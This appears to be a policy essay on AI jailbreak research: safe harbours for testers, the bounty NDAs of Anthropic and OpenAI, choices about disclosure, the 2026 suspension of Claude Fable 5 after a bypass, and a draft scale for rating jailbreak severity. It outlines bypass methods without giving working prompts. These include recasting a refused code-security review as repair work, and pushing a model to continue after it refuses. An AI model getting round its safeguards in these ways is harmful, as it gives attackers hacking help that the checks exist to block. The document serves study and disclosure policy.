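A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor, as critics of safe harbours rightly say, but it can make a hacking charge much harder to prove. Both the American and the British hacking laws depend on whether the person had permission, and a company's public authorisation of the research largely settles that. Both versions of HackerOne's statement also commit the company not to report the tester, so prosecutors may never hear of the case.

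None of this helps with material that is illegal in itself, such as sexual images of children. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say protection against criminal liability may have to come from legislation.

Third parties can also sue. If a tester directs a jailbroken agent at a stranger's website, the lab can tell a court that the tester meant well, but it can't give permission on the website owner's behalf. A promise to vouch for testers is also far less valuable than a promise to pay their legal costs, and neither Longpre and colleagues' text nor HackerOne's includes a promise to pay.

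### Can a lab tell a researcher from an attacker?

Labs have good reason to worry that misusers will claim to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the same flaws anyway and the protection applies only to people who follow strict rules. This is mostly convincing for the legal safe harbour. A promise not to sue doesn't disable any safeguards, and someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be deterred by a lawsuit over the terms of service. They would also lose the protection if the lab discovered what they were doing.

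The reply is much weaker for the technical safe harbour, because account bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If a jailbreak works one time in twenty, an attacker who is banned after ten attempts has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. An exemption that allows 50 attempts raises that to about 92%. Even if a later review closes the account, the attacker still has the answer.

A lab therefore can't rely only on users' word that they are researchers. Suppose its monitors flag 1,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to researchers, who all say so. If a tenth of the other 950 users make the same claim, only about a third of the 145 claims are true. If the lab instead accepts only people who registered in advance, and 40 of the researchers and two impostors did so, about 95% of the accepted claims are true, but ten researchers lose their accounts. These numbers are invented, but real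 labs would face the same tradeoff, and the researchers who lose their accounts are likely to include the hobbyists and accidental finders.

Monitoring alone can't distinguish a researcher from an attacker, since both may send exactly the same words. Anthropic says that for hacking requests such as exploit development, legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

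Registration supplies some of that missing context, and labs already have the tools for it. Anthropic requires participants in its security bounty to open their test accounts with a HackerOne email address and to label their requests with their HackerOne username. A lab could use the same label to exempt registered jailbreakers from automatic bans. The label gives the lab a person to contact and a record of past work, though it doesn't prove that the person is honest. The lab could leave its classifiers on throughout, since the tester wants to attack them.

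Registration also has drawbacks for testers. The lab learns who is looking for what, so a company that dislikes criticism could quietly fix one weakness before the tester has measured it, or ignore the application. Longpre and colleagues report that people without connections to a company sometimes get no reply from its researcher access programmes, and that many researchers believe knowing OpenAI staff helps. Independent reviewers would reduce such favouritism, provided the lab didn't choose only friendly ones.

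Reviewing a case afterwards suits people who never planned to find a jailbreak. A lab could suspend the account at once, then restore it if the user sends a full report within a few days and the stored conversations support it. Someone who obtained one dangerous answer, stopped and reported it leaves a very different record from someone who spent three weeks asking for help with the next step. A careful attacker could still use a jailbreak first and report it later, so the lab would have to read the conversations as well as the report. For the most dangerous subjects, it could reasonably keep the account suspended during the review.

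### What could legislation add?

Companies have been slow to offer a safe harbour voluntarily. In July 2023, leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Almost a year later, Klyman and colleagues judged that few had done so. Several companies had told the researchers that they wouldn't change their policies until the government forced them to, partly because their lawyers saw no reason to take on a risk that the law didn't require.

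Klyman and colleagues therefore asked Congress to extend the safe harbour for social media research in the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act to research on generative AI. They also wanted the Defense Department's planned bug bounty for AI models to cover unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws. They drafted legal text for the bounty but not for the safe harbour, leaving open the difficult details, such as who would decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. In 2025, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, also urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

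A statute could protect testers in ways no company can, by giving them a defence against federal prosecution and third-party claims and by stopping a lab from withdrawing its promise after an embarrassing finding. A narrower reform would protect them less. Klyman and colleagues note that even if the Copyright Office had granted the exemption it refused in 2024, researchers could still have faced claims under the CFAA.

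Testing for illegal outputs probably needs a separate scheme, because few legislators would let anyone who claims good faith generate images of child abuse. Britain's plan to let ministers authorise particular testers is a more realistic model for this than a general defence. For most other jailbreaks, a defence based on conduct would suit independent testers better, because they wouldn't need permission first.

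Even a generous law might still let labs close testers' accounts, the most common penalty, if it protects testers only from lawsuits and prosecution. Legislators could require labs to give reasons for a ban and offer an independent appeal, without forcing them to keep serving someone they believe to be dangerous. Labs could also do this now without a new law.

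## Why do some jailbreakers publish instead of reporting?

Some jailbreakers publish because reporting privately would mean giving up what they most want from the work, such as public credit, open data or pressure on the lab. Others can't find a reporting channel that will accept their jailbreak. A safe harbour makes reporting less risky, but it doesn't give the first group a reason to report or the second group somewhere to send the jailbreak.

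Jailbreakers who explain their motives in interviews tend to be ones who already publish a lot. Their statements are good evidence about the best-known jailbreakers but much weaker evidence about people who report quietly or keep a jailbreak to themselves.

### What jailbreakers say they want

The best known of these jailbreakers is Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker who usually posts his jailbreaks on X soon after a model comes out. In VentureBeat's 2024 *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, he described finding a new jailbreak as "a personal victory" over the researchers and resources on the other side. He also said he hoped to show people what AI models can really do and convince them that content filters achieve little.

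Pliny gave a more political explanation in Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), an interview with him and John V, who helps lead their hacker collective, BT6. Pliny said his work was about freedom of information and speech. He thinks safeguards have little to do with real safety, because an experienced attacker will quickly switch to another model. Someone who believes this has little reason to help a lab repair its safeguards in private. FAR.AI's cost estimates partly support him, since a fraudster can jailbreak Grok 4.5 very cheaply. But switching doesn't help an attacker who needs something that only the best-protected models can do.

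Money seems to matter less to him. He said he was not trying to get rich, though he would accept donations and grants. BT6 also does paid contract work.

People who dislike secrecy may still accept it to get access to new technology. John V said of BT6, "We're open source up until we can't be." When a company wants the group to test something under a contract that forbids talking about it, he said, the group asks to release the data, and some companies then withdraw the offer. If the choice is between secrecy and no access, the group accepts secrecy.

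The pair also want recognition. They complained that companies treat them as a "little dirty secret", and joked that Anthropic had only recently discovered a kind of attack that hackers had used for much longer. A dated public post shows who found an attack first. It also lets a hacker build a reputation without giving a real name. Latent Space disguised both men's voices for their security. OpenAI asks applicants to its biology bounty for their name and affiliation, which might be enough to make a pseudonymous hacker refuse.

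Barton-Cooper mainly wanted the labs to fix the problem. He had planned to publish his research tool's code until he realised how easily someone could turn its prompt into a jailbreak. He then spent months looking for people at the affected companies who would take a report. He thinks a lone researcher shouldn't have to decide how to handle such a discovery.

People who start out willing to report can change their minds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that when reporting channels break down, some researchers will publish to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix. They cite a case from software, in which an independent researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break promises to people acting in good faith.

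A lab can win over someone like Barton-Cooper by replying and fixing the problem, and someone who wants credit by letting them publish later under whatever name they use. Pliny's demand for open data is harder to meet, though judging by his history, he seems more flexible than his reputation.

### Pliny's dealings with the labs

Pliny took part in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025. He told Latent Space that he began with a modified version of one of his old prompts. Anthropic had trained heavily against the original, but the new version got him through about four of the eight levels. Then the website malfunctioned and stopped showing him new questions. He kept resubmitting his last answer, and the automatic judge kept accepting it until he reached the final message.

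Anthropic announced that it had fixed the fault and that nobody had won yet. Pliny, back at the first level, asked why he should start again for nothing and whether Anthropic would release the data it was collecting from volunteers. Anthropic added prize money but, by his account, did not release the data, so he did not take part in the rest of the challenge.

He said in the interview that contributors should be able to see the results of their work, but the data could come out after a delay. He also agreed to a special track in HackAPrompt, a prompt-hacking competition, on condition that the organisers release the data, which they did. A lab could offer him something similar by removing the dangerous answers and publishing the rest once it had updated its safeguards. It would still have to decide whether the attacks themselves were safe to release.

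Pliny was less patient with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) reports that he announced a jailbreak on X on August 6, 2025, and listed a drug, a firebomb, a nerve agent and malware among the things the model had helped with. OpenAI had launched a $500,000 challenge alongside the model to find new risks in it, and Pliny could have submitted his findings privately instead of posting them. According to SecurityWeek, he also claimed in June 2026 to have got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic disputed the claim.

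In July 2026, Pliny announced a technique that he said worked on every model he had tested but, unusually for him, withheld the method. If he was right, publishing it would have exposed the customers of many companies at once, and each company would have needed its own fix. Because he withheld it, the public has to take his word that it works unless a lab or another tester runs it and reports the result. The announcement alone gives a lab almost nothing to fix, so the discovery's value to defenders depends on whom he told privately.

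### What do the secrecy agreements forbid?

Anthropic lets members of its biology bounty tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal:

- any jailbreak, including one that Anthropic has fixed
- the test questions
- details of the classifiers and other safeguards
- information about the models they test
- who else takes part

Anthropic sets no end date for these restrictions. OpenAI's rule, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote it, is that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA". That sentence has no exception for fixed jailbreaks, so participants would be wise to assume it covers them. Because it includes "communications", it probably also stops participants from publishing OpenAI's reasons for rejecting their reports.

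Some of this secrecy is easy to justify. If the test questions leaked, attackers would learn which steps the lab considers most important, and future participants could prepare for the questions. Other participants may have good reasons to stay anonymous. The ban on discussing fixed jailbreaks is harder to defend, and it takes away the public credit that many jailbreakers want. Anthropic is allowed to publish what participants submit "without further obligation" to them, so it hasn't promised to name them either.

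Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly allows a participant to warn other labs. Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that works on Claude, Gemini and Grok, then submits it to Anthropic's bounty. On a plain reading of the terms, she needs Anthropic's consent before she tells Google or SpaceXAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call this legally ambiguous, and it is even less clear if she found the jailbreak on Gemini before she joined the bounty. Many NDAs exempt information that the signer already had, but the public wording from Anthropic and OpenAI contains no such exemption. It may be safer for her to write to the other companies before she signs anything.

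The lab that receives the report can share it with other members of the Frontier Model Forum under an information-sharing agreement the Forum arranged. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, a participant can't tell whether her report has reached anyone else. Telling the members also wouldn't protect users of every vulnerable model.

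Anthropic's own cyber programme for Fable 5, which requires no NDA, shows that a lab can accept jailbreaks without these restrictions.

### The case for secrecy and the critics' reply

Labs have a strong reason to stop people from publishing a jailbreak before there is a fix. An attacker often needs skill to turn a description of a software flaw into a working attack, but anyone can paste a leaked prompt into a chat window. Some groups would be ready to use one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. In July 2026, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. Customers of a tool like this don't need to know anything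 about jailbreaks.

Keeping some fixed jailbreaks secret can also be reasonable, because labs often block a technique without removing the underlying weakness, and an attacker may be able to revive it with a small change. Pliny got partway through Anthropic's challenge with a modified prompt, even though Anthropic had trained against the original.

Critics accept that a lab needs time to make repairs, but object that the NDAs go well beyond this. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that in practice the agreements protect labs' reputations more than they protect the public. The older norm in software security was a limited embargo followed by publication. Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) traces the decline of that norm to paid bounties and the platforms that manage them. AI labs seem to have copied the newer, more restrictive practice.

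Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and helped make coordinated disclosure normal, asks why anyone would agree to secrecy "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", with no guarantee of a reward. Her objection fits the biology bounties well because participants give up the right to publish when they join, before the lab decides whether their work deserves a reward. If the lab rejects their report, they get neither money nor credit.

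The reaction to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty suggests that this does put people off. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the comments on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, as largely critical. Commenters complained that participants had no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work and that nobody outside the programme had a responsible way to report. One was interested in the subject but wrote that an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". These comments don't show how many capable testers stayed away, and some of the critics may never have intended to apply. Labs could settle this fairly easily by publishing how many people they accept and how many of those then decline to sign.

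Anthropic has defended well-paid reporting channels by arguing that a malicious researcher might otherwise sell a jailbreak to criminals. That is a good reason to offer rewards, but not to demand permanent silence. Someone who would sell to criminals wouldn't want to publish anyway, because publicity would destroy the jailbreak's value. An NDA is therefore a much greater burden on people who want to tell others about their work.

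### Four ways to handle a jailbreak

A finder can publish everything immediately, publish after an embargo, publish the results without the method, or never publish. In the table, every option except immediate publication includes privately telling at least one affected developer.

| Course | Attackers | Defenders | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Can use the method until each developer blocks it | All developers learn of it, but no earlier than attackers | Anyone can check the claim |
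| Publication after an embargo | Must find the method themselves until the embargo ends | Developers who get the report have a head start | Full details, but late |
| Results without the method | Learn which models are weak, and perhaps where to start looking | Only those the finder contacts get the method | People learn of the weakness but can't easily check it |
| Permanent silence | Must find the method themselves | The developer who gets the report can fix the problem, but others may never hear of it | None |

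#### Immediate publication

Immediate publication gets a lab's attention. After the Fable 5 suspension, 0DIN, the commercial bounty company, said that a single published jailbreak "can move markets and governments". Publication also helps defenders who would never see a private report. John V says AI security start-ups collect material from Basi, the collective's public chat server of about 40,000 people, to build their own safeguards.

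Publishing a jailbreak is a poor way to inform the public about how well a model is defended overall, though. 0DIN argues that a single viral jailbreak matters less than how many others already work. A dramatic screenshot can make a well-defended model look as weak as one that almost anyone can break.

#### Publication after an embargo

An embargo usually does less harm, as long as the lab is reasonably likely to act. Suppose that 500 people would misuse a jailbreak if someone published it, while five have already found it for themselves. The lab would fix a published jailbreak in three days and a privately reported one in 60. These numbers are invented. Counting one person with a working jailbreak for one day as one unit, immediate publication leads to

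500 × 3 = 1,500

units of possible misuse, and a private report leads to

5 × 60 = 300.

If the lab ignores the private report, and the finder publishes after a 90-day embargo, the total is

5 × 90 + 500 × 3 = 1,950.

The embargo therefore leads to one-fifth as much misuse as immediate publication if the lab fixes the problem in time, and 30% more if it doesn't. On average, the embargo leads to less misuse if there is at least a 27% chance of a timely fix. A finder who has heard nothing from a company for months might reasonably put the chance lower.

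The main weakness of the sum is that it counts all misusers equally. If one of the five who already know the jailbreak is a competent terrorist, a fast fix may matter more than keeping the jailbreak from several hundred curious people. But publication might also reveal the method to a terrorist who would never have found it otherwise.

0DIN's records show how an embargo can work for jailbreaks. 0DIN (2026) published one low-severity jailbreak of three Claude models on August 11, 2026, almost a year after its disclosure date of August 19, 2025, and credited the finder by name. By then, at least one of the three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already out of service, so the details were more useful as a historical record than as a warning to current users.

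0DIN also has a commercial reason to delay publishing reports. Its *Public Disclosures* page listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, and advertised that paying customers could see reports hundreds of days early. Some of those customers presumably use the reports to protect their own products. But early access is worth more if the public has to wait longer, and each extra customer could leak a report.

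#### Results without the method

Barton-Cooper published his success rates for 23 models and a general description of his jailbreak, but not the template. He gave the template to the affected labs he could reach and offered more detail to other affected labs and to government safety institutes. He judged the limited version safe to publish partly because others had already documented every technique in it. He still worried that the results would direct attackers to the weakest models.

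This probably gave the public most of what it needed. Customers and legislators don't need a working prompt to learn that some companies' models resisted it completely and others almost never did, but they need a reason to trust the numbers. Barton-Cooper described his test questions, his grading and the settings for each model, and FAR.AI also found Gemini 3.1 Pro weak in separate tests. Pliny's announcement of July 2026 belongs in the same row of the table, but a claim that a technique works on everything is much less useful without that supporting detail.

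#### Permanent silence

Keeping a jailbreak private keeps it from casual attackers only until someone else finds it. Barton-Cooper kept his template private, but Pliny independently developed a similar jailbreak, which worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and posted about it. If a lab forbids the first person who finds a weakness to warn other companies, those companies may first hear of it from someone else who found it and has no agreement with the lab.

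Keeping a jailbreak secret also removes one reason for the lab to fix it. Under an NDA that never expires, the lab can leave its customers exposed for as long as it chooses, whereas it would have a deadline if it knew the details would come out in 90 days.

### What if there is no quick fix?

The case against publishing the method gets much stronger if publicity can't speed up the fix. In the invented example, if the fix takes 60 days however hard the lab works, immediate publication leads to 30,000 units of possible misuse, compared with 300 for a private report.

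A fixed embargo can also fail, because it can expire while models are still vulnerable. Barton-Cooper began reporting his jailbreak in September 2025, and a standard 90-day embargo would have let him release the template around the end of the year. Several developers' models were still vulnerable when he published his results in 2026. Releasing the template would have punished the slow companies, but it would also have endangered the people at risk from a weapon or a cyberattack.

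In such cases, the finder could publish the results on the agreed date and hold back the method until the affected developers have a fix. The developers would still face public pressure, and their customers would know to be careful. The developers could also watch for the technique in stored conversations, close the accounts of people who use it, or restrict the model's most dangerous uses while they work on a better defence. If nothing works for years, it may be right never to publish the exact prompt, but the public should still learn that the weakness exists and which models have it.

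How much detail a finder publishes should also depend on what the jailbreak unlocks. A prompt that makes a model write rude jokes does little harm even if nobody fixes it, so a finder can publish it at once. A model's answers about biological weapons remain dangerous after the lab has blocked the prompt, so nobody should publish them under any of the four courses.

### What if anyone can download the model?

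The usual argument for an embargo is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing a prompt also does less harm, since a capable attacker can retrain a private copy and may not need a jailbreak.

That makes Pliny's post about gpt-oss easier to defend than a similar post about a model that runs only on OpenAI's servers. A private report could at most have helped OpenAI with its next release, while the early post warned businesses building products on the model not to rely on its refusals.

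A short embargo can still be worthwhile, for two reasons. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add their own classifiers if warned. Retraining a model also takes some skill and equipment, so a ready-made prompt could help people who have neither.

The finder should also test whether the prompt works on closed models before posting it. Barton-Cooper's template worked on nearly every request to DeepSeek's open-weight models and on most requests to some of Google's closed models. Publishing it because DeepSeek couldn't recall its models would also have exposed Google's, which could still be fixed.

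## Who decides how serious a jailbreak is?

The lab whose model was jailbroken usually decides, because it receives the reports and writes the rules. In June 2026, however, the US government overruled Anthropic, which had judged a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 to be minor. Officials considered it a threat to national security, and their order led the company to withdraw the model worldwide for almost three weeks. The two sides had no common scale for rating severity, so Anthropic has since drafted one.

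### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyber-defence programme, could use it. Fable 5 was open to everyone, so Anthropic relied on its safeguards to keep the public from using the model's hacking abilities.

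Pliny soon claimed to have broken those safeguards. He posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was Fable 5's system prompt. Anthropic rejected the claim in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Anthropic said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a technique that works on nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. It added that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general, public information.

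Pliny may well have got past one layer, the model's training to refuse. Many people would call that a jailbreak, but Anthropic's definition is stricter. Anthropic was also best placed to know which model had written each answer, because it keeps the records, but everyone else had to rely on its account.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a different bypass that week and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier lab's models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and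 the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

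The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison, who was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

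### What did the Amazon researchers find?

Few outsiders have read Amazon's report. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security. She wrote in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers gave the models some code with publicly known flaws and some with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they reworded the request as ordinary repair work. They then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

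Moussouris concluded that this was not a bypass, because defenders find, repair and test flaws this way every day. Anthropic chose her, but she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) gives a more balanced reading. The model had to find the flaws before it could repair them, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses. But the technique did not unlock Mythos's most dangerous ability, linking several flaws into a complete attack without human help.

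The government never published a technical case. Officials told Anthropic that the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, and reportedly reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. This suggests the administration cared less about the particular flaws in the report than about how easily someone had bypassed the safeguards on such a capable model.

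Officials were also unhappy with Anthropic's response. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Another source blamed a "lack of seriousness" at the company. Anthropic maintained that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same work.

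The Pentagon and Anthropic had already fallen out over military uses of Anthropic's models, and officials distrusted the way the company had extended access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan report, citing The Washington Post, that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being its main cause. AISI found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI worked to block before launch, and the model was not withdrawn.

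Amazon has said the least. AWS published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* the day before Fable 5 returned to Amazon's cloud service. In it, AWS security chief Amy Herzog wrote that the most important purpose of the safeguards was to stop adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". She said that Amazon's red team had helped improve the safeguards, but did not say how serious the original finding was.

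Amazon had close ties to Anthropic. It belongs to Project Glasswing, sells access to Claude and has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, with plans for up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon therefore had a lot to lose from a suspension, so it is less likely to have exaggerated the finding to hurt Anthropic. Politico reported that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, so the testing may not have been entirely Amazon's own idea. A hobbyist with the same result could not have raised it with the Treasury secretary.

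Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could review code in a similar way. According to Moussouris, her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report when they signed. Their letter is therefore poor evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence about what other models can do, since many of the signers use those models at work.

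### Should severity depend on the rule or the result?

The security writer Bruce Schneier took a simpler view than the letter's signatories, judging the jailbreak by the rule it broke. In *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, Schneier (2026) noted that within days someone had got round the guardrails Anthropic had put on Fable 5 to prevent its use for cyberattacks. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by uplift, meaning how much more an attacker could do with the model's help than with other available tools.

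To measure the uplift, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Many weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the technique can do. The flaws were easy enough for every model tested to find, so the test can't show whether the same wording would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. To settle that, testers would need to try the technique on flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, and Anthropic's published account describes no such test.

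Anthropic's other argument concerns its safety margin. Anthropic sorts hacking requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits
- lower-risk work of the same kind, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- harmless work, such as debugging

Anthropic intends its classifiers to block the first two groups. They also block much of the third group and some of the fourth as a safety margin, which Anthropic made much wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic therefore has little interest in withholding the answers that fall inside the margin.

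If outsiders count every broken rule equally, a cautious lab looks worse than a careless one, because blocking borderline requests gives testers more rules to break. A lab that answers the same requests freely has no jailbreaks to report from those requests. Labs could then improve their record by refusing less.

But Amazon's finding doesn't clearly fall within the margin. Finding simple flaws belongs in the third group, but writing an exploit normally belongs in the second, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Anthropic could still call the jailbreak minor because its definition of a minor jailbreak includes some ambiguous requests. The decision was closer than the word "minor" suggests, though an independent judge might have reached the same one, given how easily other models wrote the exploit.

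Judging by the rule also has an advantage that Anthropic's approach lacks. A failed safeguard is a warning even when the first answer to get through is harmless, because the next one may not be. The officials' position is most defensible on these grounds. It becomes much less defensible if the standard is that nobody may ever bypass a safeguard, as officials were reportedly demanding. That same month, Apostol Vassilev of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the department that issued the order, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

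### What the fix cost

Senior Anthropic staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Over the following two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

The new classifier stopped the reported technique almost completely, but it also refused harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change and agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an emergency order to restrict the model.

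Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was wrong about the specific technique, which Anthropic did block, but right that the model would become less useful to defenders. After it came back, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stopped them. Resilient Cyber reported that even a request for recent research on jailbreaks triggered the guardrails, and Fable 5 handed the request to Opus 4.8.

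That handover also limits what the fix achieved, because Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit. The user may still get the answer unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request. By Anthropic's measure of severity, the new classifier probably did more to reassure the government than to hinder attackers.

Anthropic later recovered some of the lost usefulness. It says Fable 5.1's classifiers flag fewer innocent requests than Fable 5's did at launch. But it kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and the classifiers still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5.

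### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. It had begun developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

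An assessor first scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | Other tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work on? | One vulnerability | Many different ones |
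| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill does an attack take? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or as good as public |

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise, a high score on one axis can offset a low score on another. A jailbreak that gives many people a little help might score 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes, for a total of 7. One that gives a few people a lot of help might score 4, 2, 1 and 0, which also adds up to 7.

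*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. Anthropic assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a harmless demonstration of a database attack that common tutorials already teach.

An assessor may raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which prevents a lab from explaining away an embarrassing score. Anthropic gives several possible reasons for raising the level. A single answer may be dangerous enough, for instance if it reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. There may be no fix in the near future, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with others that haven't been fixed.

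### The same jailbreak at two dates

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate capability gain. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a critical flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a lot of business software. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell when no other tool could, it would have given an attacker a way into huge numbers of systems whose owners didn't know they were exposed. The capability gain would have been large, so the jailbreak would have received a severe rating.

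If the same prompt produced the same answer today, the attacker would learn nothing new, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. The capability gain would be zero, so scoring would stop and the jailbreak would drop to CJS-0. The rating would fall because other available tools have improved, even though the model behaved identically both times.

This drop doesn't break the rule against lowering a score, which applies only within a single assessment. A later assessment starts again from the tools available at the time. A slow assessor could benefit from this, because if a lab takes six months to rate a jailbreak, rival models may have caught up, and a finding that was severe when it arrived may look trivial.

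Many real cases would also be more worrying than this example. Log4Shell is less dangerous now partly because defenders know about it and can patch it. If several AI models can find a flaw that nobody has patched, jailbreaking one more of them adds little capability, but the flaw is as dangerous as ever. Each lab could truthfully say that its rivals' models do the same, and every jailbreak would get a low score. Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, but the same logic would be even riskier in biology, where knowledge of a weapon can spread without a patch.

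### Who uses the scale?

In late November 2026, Anthropic still described the framework on its page as an early draft. Anthropic seems to be the only developer that has publicly adopted the framework's language, which it used in the system card for Fable 5.1. Herzog welcomed the framework as a "first structure for issue severity and response", but she didn't commit Amazon to using it. Anthropic doesn't name OpenAI among its partners.

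0DIN, the commercial jailbreak bounty, and Anthropic rate severity differently. 0DIN treats the number of affected models and companies as a central part of severity, so its *Jailbreak Evaluation* rates a technique that works on ten models as far more dangerous than one that works on a single model. Anthropic's approach can rate the broader technique lower, because attackers gain less from an ability that ten models already offer. 0DIN's score is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, while Anthropic's is more useful for judging how much damage one model's failure adds.

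The software security group OWASP is developing a broader scale, AIVSS, which also covers problems such as poisoned training data. Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body like OWASP should run any common standard, because people will doubt a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. Its writer has an interest in this proposal as a founding member of AIVSS. But the founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and two US agencies with a stake in the question, so moving the work to OWASP wouldn't leave it solely to outsiders.

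### Can labs grade their own failures?

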